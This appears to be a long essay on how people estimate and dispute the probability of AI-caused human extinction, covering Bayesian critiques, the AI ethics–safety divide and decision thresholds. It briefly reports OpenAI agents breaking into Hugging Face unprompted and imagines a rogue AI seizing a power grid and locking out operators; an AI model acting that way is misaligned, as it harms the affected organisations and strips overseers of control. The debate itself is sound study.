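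We can't work out how likely AI is to kill everyone from the history of a movement. That history is more relevant to definitions of doom that include losing humanity's potential, because those depend on someone's idea of what the future should be like. Hubinger avoided this problem by writing "kill all humans". He also said that Anthropic had no plan, which gave critics something to hold the company to, so it seems unlikely that he was evading accountability. However, his admission doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

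The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), doubt that AI has the powers people fear. In *AGI* (2025), an episode of their podcast, they called *AI 2027* "an elaborate science fiction scenario". A year later, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they criticised Sanders's panel. Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). A more careful estimate than Hubinger's wouldn't answer their objection, because they reject the picture of AI that such estimates are based on.

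Bender made that comment in May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and showed that AI agents can do serious damage without being told to. Someone who shares her view could answer, as the two writers in the Breakthrough Journal do, that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and that hacking a company falls far short of killing everyone.

Critics of the companies also say that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as pollution and exploited workers. Lichtenberg's account suggests that the opposite may have happened in September, when people already angry about data centres were more receptive to Coxon's warning. One episode can't settle whether such warnings distract people, but people can worry about both kinds of harm.

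### What anyone knows about motives

Many of the reactions to Hubinger's post were theories about why he wrote it, and the most common was that it was advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion according to Axios, and a company might look more valuable if its product seemed powerful enough to end the world.

That shows Anthropic had something to gain, but not that Hubinger was trying to help it. Coxon had denied that his own warning was a marketing stunt, though someone running a stunt would also deny it. Investors could also read in the post that the company couldn't control what it hoped to build. AI researchers had been giving similar estimates for years before the share sale, which makes it more likely that Hubinger was saying what he thought.

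Newport had a different theory, that the companies' leaders believe a superintelligent machine will either save the world or destroy it, but he said he was guessing. Lambert thought Coxon was sincere but had coordinated somewhat with the media, since Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. He also suspected that Coxon had asked campaign groups for help, but presented no proof.

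Talking Points Memo was also suspicious of the companies, but it cautioned left-leaning critics against dismissing every warning as a scare tactic because doing so suited what they already believed. Even a proven motive would settle little about the risk, since a speaker's motive doesn't determine whether a claim is true.

### Are vague warnings any better?

Gold wanted Hubinger to warn people in words, but words can carry as much authority as a percentage. Coxon's post was frightening without a number, and readers took him seriously because he had worked at both companies. Axios reported on 9 September that the post had over 110 million views. The BBC reported more than 10 million for Hubinger's reply, which did include a number.

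Warnings in words are also harder to check. Harford recalls Tetlock's complaint that a prediction such as "Ruritania may soon be facing a currency crisis" sounds impressive but includes no definition of a crisis and no deadline. Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade has a deadline, but if that doesn't happen, he can still truthfully say that it could have.

Hubinger could say much the same about his 10%, since survival would be only weak evidence against it. But in the meantime his number commits him to more than Gold's own warning that AI "poses serious risks", because people can compare the number with the expert panel's estimate, check it against his other beliefs, and ask him in 2028 whether it has changed.

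The critics have a stronger case when they ask for more than a number. Talking Points Memo suggested imagining a rogue AI that seizes the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks out its operators. Engineers can investigate whether that is possible and what would prevent it without assigning it a probability. The figure ">10%" is also rather vague, because it covers both 11% and 90%. Hubinger would have been easier to hold to account if he had also given an upper figure, described how he expected the disaster to happen, and said what would make him lower his estimate.

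## What do critics within AI safety and rationalism object to?

Rationalists and AI safety researchers have criticised their own habit of stating probabilities almost since it began. Some think credences are the wrong tool for thinking about advanced AI, while others only want people to use them better. The two objections are easy to confuse. The post *EAs should use less Bayesian reasoning* argued that people are badly calibrated, anchor on one another's numbers and fail to distinguish between very small probabilities. A reader replied that all three criticisms were compatible with Bayesianism. Bayesians also want accurate credences, so someone persuaded by the criticisms should try to become a better Bayesian.

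### Turning a feeling into a number

Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to spread Bayesian reasoning among rationalists, but in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008) he advised against making up probabilities without a decent basis. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. Someone trying to catch a ball should trust her reflexes rather than work out the odds for each patch of grass. The laws of probability still limit what she can know about the ball, but she doesn't have to calculate anything. Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* that the theorems behind Bayesian reasoning imply that people should act as if they had probabilities, but not that they should write any down.

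Yudkowsky's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published papers arguing that it could not destroy the world. At a conference on global catastrophes, a speaker estimated that there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance the papers were wrong and, if they were, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of destruction, or about 6,700 expected deaths in a world of 6.7 billion people.

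Yudkowsky would have accepted this reasoning if it had been put in words, but he thought the numbers gave it false authority. He thought they also made it look as if one more physics paper might settle the matter, when the speaker could object that any paper might be wrong. He suggested debating a general rule instead, such as whether to ban physics experiments whenever we can't be certain they are safe. People discussing a rule would probably remember more past cases and think of more consequences.

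He may have overstated his point about further papers. If two safety arguments use different evidence, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong could be as low as 1 in a million. It will be higher if they share a mistaken theory. Numbers help people discuss how much a second paper should reassure them.

Yudkowsky also admitted his feelings were inconsistent. He would be more alarmed by a lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. But he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once, which implies the collider was more dangerous. He did not try to resolve the contradiction, because making two beliefs agree doesn't make either accurate.

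The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, disagreed. He pointed out that most reasoning about social questions doesn't start from figures, so Yudkowsky's rule would forbid numbers almost everywhere. Hanson preferred to make up a number and change it as soon as it conflicted with his other numbers, because having to choose a number helps people find their mistakes.

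The experiments on numbers and words give each of them some support, since precise percentages helped practised forecasters but made officials at the National War College less accurate. People who state a p(doom) are more like the officials, so Yudkowsky's advice seems better for them. Following it doesn't make anyone more modest, though. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very confident forecast without a percentage.

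### Numbers in place of reasons

In March 2024 Ben Landau-Taylor, of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, published the essay *Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning*. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes a related piece in which he says that researchers have worked out the conditions under which combining people's forecasts is useful, and that forecasts of AGI are "a very long way" from meeting them. This objection applies to one kind of forecast, so someone could accept it and still use probabilities for elections.

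Even people who know each other's work well can struggle to learn the reasons behind a probability. Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demski gave about a 50% chance that, by 2029, a general AI would be improving itself rapidly and without limit. Benson-Tilsen could see from this estimate where they disagreed, but he had to ask Demski for his reasons. They had discussed the subject occasionally before recording a video call about it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen says he came away "somewhat unsatisfied" because he still didn't understand how Demski and others had become so confident.

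Alexander replied to this kind of complaint that a probability is often the result of a lot of reasoning. One of his readers on Astral Codex Ten thought critics should attack people for not showing that reasoning and leave the concept of probability alone. The reader compared critics who attack the concept itself to someone who warns against a Ponzi scheme by saying that money is made up.

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* accepts the complaint and recommends publishing a model with each number, so that readers can change the inputs. It praises one by Nuño Sempere, who looked at how often past technologies had advanced in sudden jumps. He gave a 30% chance that AI would make a large jump at some point and, if so, a chance of about 2% a year. Over 25 years this comes to

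0.3 × (1 − 0.98²⁵) ≈ 12%

A critic who thinks the 30% should be 50% can see at once that the answer becomes 20%.

The post also argues that the two sides in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* would probably have agreed more if they had used models like this. Its author searched the study's 150-page report for several such models and found only two references, both to a podcast appearance by one model's creator. But Carlsmith's model gives anything from about 1% to 40% with his own low and high values, so two people could both use it and still disagree widely.

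### Models that hide weak assumptions

A model can also make a guess harder to notice. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal gives an example with unusually good data. Researchers had recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between an attack's size and its frequency. Titotal extrapolated this relationship to an attack that would kill everyone and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, but advised readers not to take the figure very seriously.

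The data cover attacks whose sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand, but the line has to be extended over a further factor of ten million. If it bends down slightly there, the true probability could be a thousand times smaller. The slope had also changed considerably during the fifty years. Someone who saw only the 13,000 attacks and the final answer could easily think the answer came from the data.

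In 2025 titotal, who often writes for effective altruists, made a similar criticism of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. One part of the model used AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. Titotal objected that, under this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite within a few years almost regardless of what AI can do today.

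A simplified version shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and we want to know when AI will manage tasks that take a person 10,000 hours, or about five working years.

| Longest task AI can do now | If every doubling takes six months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6.6 years | 3.8 years |
| One second | 12.6 years | 4.6 years |

If doubling is steady, an AI that can do only one-second tasks needs about six years longer than one that can do one-hour tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the difference is less than a year, and the forecast can't exceed five years from any starting point, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The 10% assumption therefore affects the forecast far more than the measurements of current AI do, even though the measurements look like the scientific part of the model.

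An infinite horizon isn't absurd in itself, since an AI that could do tasks of any length would have one. But the forecasters had chosen the 10% by judgement. They accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model. That summer, Lifland gave corrections to the model as one reason for pushing back his AGI forecast. The forecasters also defended the exercise, arguing that anyone who wants to include every important influence on AI progress has to guess some of the numbers, and that a published model lets other people see the guesses. Titotal's critique is good evidence for this last point, because titotal couldn't have written it if the forecasters had published only the date 2027.

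Titotal accepts splitting a forecast into steps, although errors in the steps can multiply. But Titotal thinks estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are "not informative" and more likely to confuse people. The examples support only the weaker conclusion that we shouldn't trust the final number. A model can still help us find out which assumption the answer depends on.

### Ideas that are vague or missing

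Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) that credences suit statements that are simply true or false, and that most interesting statements aren't. Suppose a friend says humanity will be extinct in 100 years, and by then our descendants have engineered themselves into another species, or everyone is frozen and waiting for revival. Ngo says there may be no fact about whether she meant to count these cases as extinction, because she had never considered them. A more careful definition of doom would help, but nobody can list every strange future in advance.

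Ngo would prefer people to compare whole models of the world by how close they are to the truth. For example, treating the Earth as a sphere is wrong in detail but much more accurate than treating it as flat.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Bayesians can already handle vagueness by treating the friend's meaning as an unknown and giving each possible meaning a probability, even if no further evidence could settle which is right. Ngo later answered that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives at least 80% to "the Earth is a sphere" because it is mostly true. That statement implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, so he would have to give at least 80% to that claim too, even though mountains make it false.

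Wentworth can answer this, because "sphere" has a rough meaning in the first statement and an exact one in the second, and under the exact meaning the first is false too. Demski partly defended Ngo. He thought degrees of truth were useful for sentences that refer to themselves, such as "this sentence is false", but agreed with Wentworth that what Ngo needed would probably turn out to look Bayesian.

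Ngo's point about discovery is harder to answer. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half the possibilities, so 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from everyone alive. Thousands of people have doctorates in fundamental physics. Ngo says that if each had contributed one bit about how to combine quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. They haven't, because most of the work is inventing a theory good enough to test, and people can use Bayes' theorem only to choose between theories they already have.

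Someone estimating p(doom) faces this problem too. Suppose a researcher can think of several ways AI might develop and sets aside 30% for ways that haven't occurred to her. Her estimate then depends partly on the chance of doom within that 30%, about which she knows nothing specific. If that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, her total could be anywhere in a range 30 points wide. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen makes the related complaint that a probability mixes things he has models of with things he doesn't.

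Ngo made an earlier attempt at this argument in *Against strong bayesianism*, which includes a dialogue between a keen beginner and an experienced Bayesian. The beginner asks whether he should update on every odd thought, describe the entire universe in each hypothesis and calculate credences to many digits. The Bayesian keeps telling him not to bother and to use common sense. Engineers also ignore most of physics when they build a bridge, as a defender could point out, but they know which parts they can safely ignore. It is much less clear which parts of ideal reasoning someone can drop when thinking about superintelligence.

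Ngo thinks credences work well for bets and prediction markets, where people have already listed the possible answers and exactly one will be true, and he doesn't want to abolish them. He also says that nobody should be very confident about a subject as poorly understood as superintelligence. This counts against a p(doom) of 0.001% as well as one of 99%.

### Agreement that comes from deference

Another reason Benson-Tilsen is reluctant to give probabilities is that they seem to feed "information cascades", in which people adopt a belief because others hold it. Titotal describes how this might happen with mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules. A prominent thinker writes a report and guesses a 5% chance that the bacteria will cause doom. A few others read it and settle near 5%. Newcomers notice that all the experts say about 5% and decide it would be arrogant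 to disagree. If the first guess had been 0.1%, everyone might now be repeating that.

It is often sensible to defer to people who know more, but it causes trouble when people publish the resulting estimate without saying they deferred. A person's independent impression is what she would believe on her own evidence and reasoning. Her all-things-considered view also takes account of what other people think. Hinton gave both in 2024, but most people give one number and don't say which it is.

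Suppose Ann's independent impression is 10%, and Bea's and Carl's are both 2%. Ann publishes her 10% first. Bea averages it with her own 2% and publishes 6%. Carl averages his 2% with both published figures and also publishes 6%. A reader sees 10%, 6% and 6%, which average 7.3%, and may be impressed that three people came so close. If Ann had published last and everyone had used the same method, the reader would have seen 2%, 2% and 4.7%, which average 2.9%. Their independent impressions average 4.7% whatever the order.

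It is hard to know how often this happens with p(doom). Lifland thought the people around him had influenced one of his forecast dates, but few other forecasters have been as candid. The estimates vary too much for everyone to be copying the same source. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Deference could still explain why people in the same office or online forum agree with each other and not with outsiders.

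This criticism is about how people share their credences. They could fix much of the problem by writing down an independent impression before reading anyone else's and publishing it separately from their all-things-considered view, which they should still use for decisions. Someone who copies a friend's date for AGI can also learn to repeat the friend's arguments, so it is worth asking such a person which argument actually changed their mind.

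### "Even just 1%"

The philosopher David Thorstad used to work at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to effective altruism, and now writes Reflective Altruism, a blog criticising the movement's claims about existential risk and the far future. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". A critic says that a dramatic claim is implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. Its defenders offer no new evidence, but say that the claim surely deserves at least a 1% chance, and that 1% is enough because so much is at stake.

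His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, the claim that the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk stays at 10% a century, humanity can expect to last about nine more centuries. If it soon falls to 0.001% a century, humanity can expect to last about 100,000 centuries. So even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true adds about 1,000 expected centuries and makes preventing extinction today look over a hundred times as valuable. A one-in-a-million chance adds only about ten years, so the argument depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

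Thorstad calls the 1% a manufactured probability. He says anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes, for example that a dictator named Carol will torture every living being for a very long time, or that everyone in the future will have to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give the second claim a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At most a hundred incompatible claims can each have a 1% chance, so most invented claims must get far less. He therefore thinks anyone who assigns 1% to a particular claim should argue for that figure.

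He adds that people can't keep using the gambit without making their conclusion less likely. If someone needs four independent claims to be true and gives each a 1% chance, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 100 million.

Titotal describes how modesty can lead someone to a probability that is far too high. An imaginary friend called Ed is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. Ed says he knows so little about volcanoes that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen, so he answers 5%. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high.

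Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism whom Thorstad had criticised by name, replied that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible before looking at the evidence. He takes Thorstad to assume that humanity almost certainly won't settle other star systems in the next two thousand years, and he finds that degree of certainty extraordinary. He thinks Thorstad unfairly treats his own starting point as the default and asks only the other side for extensive argument. Chappell points out that people insure their houses against fire without thinking a fire is likely. He also warns that people who refuse to give any number usually end up treating the risk as zero.

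Thorstad is willing to give numbers, as he does for the carols, but he wants a supporting argument for any number much above zero. Chappell is right that very low numbers need support too. That support is easier to find for the carols than for an AI catastrophe, since several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

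## How do AI ethics and AI safety researchers misread each other's talk of probability?

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about probabilities, but each has engaged with the other's arguments. AI safety researchers seldom have that kind of exchange with researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms, justice and power. People on each side sometimes misunderstand what the other means by giving a probability or refusing to give one.

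### How far apart the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field, either safety or ethics. If the two fields were equally large and researchers chose co-authors regardless of field, the figure would be about 50%.

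The true divide may be narrower. About half of these authors used terms from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if all the remaining collaborations are between a safety author and an ethics author. This suggests that Roytburg and Miller left out the authors who used both fields' terms or assigned each one to a side.

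Roytburg and Miller also warn that very few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score what 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers say about the other field, and partly checked the scores by hand. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers rejected the other side's approach outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged", but someone writing about bias in face recognition may have no reason to discuss superintelligence.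 Their sample also leaves out social media and forums, where people may be ruder.

None of this research asked people how they interpret a p(doom), so nobody knows how common the following misreadings are.

### A credence heard as a measured rate

Hubinger's figure was a credence, but Gold feared the public would assume it came from data. Clear examples of ethics researchers making this mistake are hard to find, but they could easily make it because many percentages in their field are measured rates, such as how often a system misidentifies a face.

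In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) want ethics researchers to use credences too. They reviewed 22 studies of whether AI hiring tools are fair. Of the 28 evaluations in those studies, 21 gave single figures without indicating how much they might vary. None formally expressed the uncertainty that comes from not knowing enough about the world.

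Wilson and colleagues recommend subjective probabilities for this, and suggest giving them as ranges. If an evaluator says an AI model has a 25–50% chance of producing false information, she means she considers that at least as likely as getting heads on two coin tosses in a row, and no more likely than getting heads on one. The range describes her beliefs, given what she knows.

Wilson and colleagues tried this on data from an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names suggested different races and genders. For one model, they compared how often Black men and white men reached the top 50. By a common rule of thumb, a selection is discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the other's. The rankings failed that test 55.41% of the time, and failed a looser test with a two-thirds threshold 20.72% of the time. After allowing for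 sampling error, they suggested that the chance of harm was between 19.67% and 56.70%.

This range mostly reflects two definitions of harm, much as Christiano's figures differed because he was answering different questions about doom. The range doesn't cover the possibility that real employers use these models differently, for instance by having a person check the rankings. Wilson and colleagues call their knowledge "weak" for reasons like this, and say that listing every source of doubt would probably be impossible. The report card they designed for the public describes this kind of uncertainty as "high" and leaves out the range.

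So ethics researchers also rely on credences, though the review suggests that few use them formally. A measured rate becomes a forecast only when someone judges that the next case will resemble the earlier ones. A fairness researcher who uses the 55% to predict what will happen at a new company is making that judgement, but she has nearly 40,000 test rankings to start from. Hubinger has no comparable data for his 10%, so a critic who understands that it is a credence can still object that it rests on too little evidence.

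### A warning heard as marketing

In June 2023, a month after Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, Timnit Gebru questioned whether warnings of an existential threat from AI deserved serious attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she saw such talk as a "diversion tactic" by people who invest heavily in AI companies. She also doubted the credibility of people who had gone from praising AI to warning about it.

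Some of those giving warnings ran AI companies, but Hinton said he left Google mainly so he could criticise it freely. Gebru could accept that he was sincere and still argue that warnings like his draw attention away from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument step by step, starting from several supposed effects of talking about extinction. These include more investment in AI and more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves. The researchers found no evidence that such talk had increased investment. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They did not test that explanation, so the claim about investment remains unproven rather than refuted. One of the seven co-authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about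 existential risk.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that safety has overshadowed ethics. In a sample of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, safety research grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking ethics. But the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers could have grown too. Funders or researchers abandoning ethics for safety would be better evidence that safety distracts from ethics.

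### A 10% risk heard as a tiny one

Roytburg and Miller summarise the distraction argument as an objection to focusing on "low-probability, high-impact existential risks". Many people in AI safety would not describe their own view this way. Hubinger, who puts the risk at 10%, can consider it urgent without counting future people, whereas someone who put it at one in a billion would have to count an enormous number of them to justify making it the world's top priority.

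Critics may be thinking of the argument about future people, which some effective altruists do make. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to say that all AI safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most.

Some people who call the risk low understand safety researchers and disagree with them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" because she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. A safety researcher who replied that 10% is not a tiny probability would only be repeating his estimate. He and Mitchell would disagree about AI, much as Robins and Shapira do, and could discuss that disagreement without giving a number.

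### No number heard as no risk

Field uses the term "AI risk skepticism" for two different positions, "doubt towards AGI threat models or the belief that AGI risks are unfounded". Someone who doubts a particular story about how AI could take over may think that the danger is unknown. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention a harsher label, "AI capability deniers", which people use to dismiss ethics researchers. Bender and Hanna do doubt that AI has the powers people fear, but many other critics don't.

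Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who is affiliated with Google DeepMind, fits neither camp. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), she gives no p(doom) and observes that "societies may never converge on extinction probabilities". But she calls existential risk from AI a legitimate research topic and has worked on it herself. She objects to making extinction the only or most urgent reason for AI policy.

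Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár had earlier reviewed 383 safety papers published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. Kasirzadeh therefore wants governments to treat AI more like aviation, with required tests and a confidential database where companies report near misses. People with very different p(doom)s could support both measures. They would be less likely to agree on whether to stop companies from building superintelligence. Someone who thinks the first serious failure could kill everyone will also doubt that we can learn enough from near misses in time.

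Some survey evidence also suggests that people outside technical safety research take extinction seriously. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 safety and ethics researchers to rate four dangers. The respondents put human extinction and biased decisions in the higher-risk half, and technical researchers and those who study AI's effects on society gave similar ratings.

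The ratings combined likelihood with severity, so they could hide a disagreement between someone who thinks extinction is likely and someone who thinks it is very unlikely but would be terrible. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through a conference meant for both communities, where mutual sympathy is probably higher than usual. Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one research area.

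Someone who refuses to give a p(doom) still has to decide what to do. If she opposes spending anything on preventing an AI catastrophe, a safety researcher can reasonably say that she is acting as if the risk were negligible. But he has to ask first which precautions she would support, because he can't infer them from her refusal.

### Criticism heard as ignorance

In August 2024 Shapira devoted an episode of his podcast Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that p(doom) estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. The episode notes call the argument "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". They also call Bayesian epistemology "the one true epistemology" and recommend Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events.

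But Narayanan and Kapoor accept such probabilities in principle. They object to the evidence behind these ones, and a Bayesian can do the same.

Suppose Priya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, then hears a safety researcher put it at 10%. How much she should change her estimate depends on how much more likely he would be to say this if AI were on course for catastrophe than if it were not. If those chances are 60% and 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and her credence should rise only to about 2.4%. If they are 50% and 10%, the ratio is 5, and her credence should rise to about 9%.

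Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasters' skill and about who chooses to enter the field are reasons to think the ratio is close to 1. Shapira could reply that safety researchers have good arguments, which would make their opinions more informative. Both sides can accept Bayes' theorem and still disagree about this.

Shapira answered Kapoor point by point, including on asteroids and forecasting tournaments, so his response was more than an insult. But a listener who had read only the notes might think Kapoor needed a statistics lesson. Kapoor is also not a typical member of the ethics camp. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, lists people who see AI as a normal technology separately from AI ethicists.

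Some people who work on the technical side of AI also distrust numbers. An industry researcher told Bo and colleagues that people are obsessed with reducing everything to a single metric. "It's literally a number we decided," the researcher said. The researcher was talking about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, but many people make the same complaint about p(doom).

### Which harms come first, and who must justify a claim

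The two communities would disagree about which harms deserve attention first even if they understood each other perfectly. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but someone with a p(doom) of 10% also gives a 90% chance that surveillance will go on mattering. To set priorities, that person would have to know how far extra work could reduce each danger, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

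Silva argues that racism against Black people is itself catastrophic, and that safety researchers who leave it out have already decided whose suffering counts. In their safety frameworks, most leading AI companies state what they will do if their models become too dangerous in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They have no similar rule for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover discrimination.

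Silva also reports that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. The number is low partly because the method put each paper into a single category and defined ethics to include research on discrimination, so papers mainly about racist AI would usually be left out of the safety count. The frameworks are stronger evidence, because the companies chose what to cover.

Two people could both have a p(doom) of 10% and still disagree about which AI harms to address first. One might want to prevent the largest expected loss of life, while the other might think society's first duty is to people AI is already harming.

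They might also disagree about who has to justify a claim about risk, and to whom. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify restrictions to the people they restrict. Silva objects that companies wrote their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities their systems affect. Many safety researchers would agree that companies should have to show their systems are safe, but they might trust technical experts to judge the evidence, while Silva wants the people at risk to have a say.

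It is also hard to choose a standard of evidence that is fair to both kinds of harm. Governments that act only on measured harms can never act to prevent extinction. But if they act on any sincere estimate of risk, the person with the most frightening estimate can always claim priority over a job applicant who can show that an AI system rejected her because of her race.

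## How can one decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

A government that can't tell whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2% or 17% may still be able to decide whether to pay for a safeguard. It only has to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the price.

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit (a billion dollars, say) and removes a tenth of the chance of losing 1,000 units. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the safeguard saves 0.1 × 1,000 × *p*, or 100*p*, on average. This exceeds the cost when *p* is above 1%.

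| Probability of the loss | Average saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 3% | 3 | 2 |
| 17% | 17 | 16 |

People who put the risk at 2% and 17% should both buy the safeguard, so they don't need to settle which estimate is right. People who put it at 0.4% and 3% do need to settle it, even though their estimates are closer together, because the safeguard is worth buying at 3% but not at 0.4%.

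A reader commenting on Hanania's article about expert surveys wrote that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies. That is right for precautions that require little sacrifice, but more demanding ones are justified only at higher probabilities. If a safeguard were worthwhile only when the chance of extinction exceeded 5%, someone who believed 2% would reject it and someone who believed 17% would still accept it.

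A doctoral student who commented on an article by Marcus recommends working out the thresholds, the probabilities at which a decision would change, before estimating the risk. If a government would do the same thing at any probability between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, it has no reason to refine the estimate. If the plausible estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, more research may be worthwhile. The student admits that choosing the thresholds is much harder than estimating the risk.

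We can calculate what that research is worth. Suppose 0.4% and 3% seem equally likely. Buying the safeguard without knowing which is right gains (−0.6 + 2)/2, or 0.7 units on average. Someone who found out first would buy it only at 3%, and would gain (0 + 2)/2, or 1 unit on average. Settling the question is therefore worth 0.3 units. Someone torn between 2% and 17% would buy the safeguard either way, so for this decision the answer is worth nothing to them.

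The estimate must also describe the risk without the safeguard being considered. A comment under Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.4% because she assumes these restrictions, governments can't use her estimate as a reason not to impose them.

### When the safeguard has risks of its own

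One safeguard would be to let only a few licensed companies build the most powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that such "nonproliferation" policies can backfire. If many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

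If the rule adds a 0.1% chance of a separate loss of 1,000 units, that adds one unit to the average loss from adopting it, and the threshold rises from 1% to 2%. If it adds a 1% chance, the threshold rises to 11%, and people who believe 2% and 17% no longer agree about the rule.

A government may not know whether a policy increases or reduces the danger it is meant to address. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rule removes a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds a tenth. On average it removes only 2% of the risk, so the threshold for p(doom) is 5%. If the chances are 50–50, no p(doom) is high enough to justify the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. Uncertainty about direction is a more serious problem for the threshold argument than the vagueness of p(doom), though it affects some policies much more than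 others. Requiring companies to report accidents, for example, seems unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe.

A safeguard that delays AI also delays whatever good AI would do. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how much better great wealth could make people's lives. If extinction is worth 0, life without powerful AI is worth 1, and life with it is worth 1.1, the planner should accept a risk of up to about 9%. If life with powerful AI is worth 100 instead, she should accept up to 99%.

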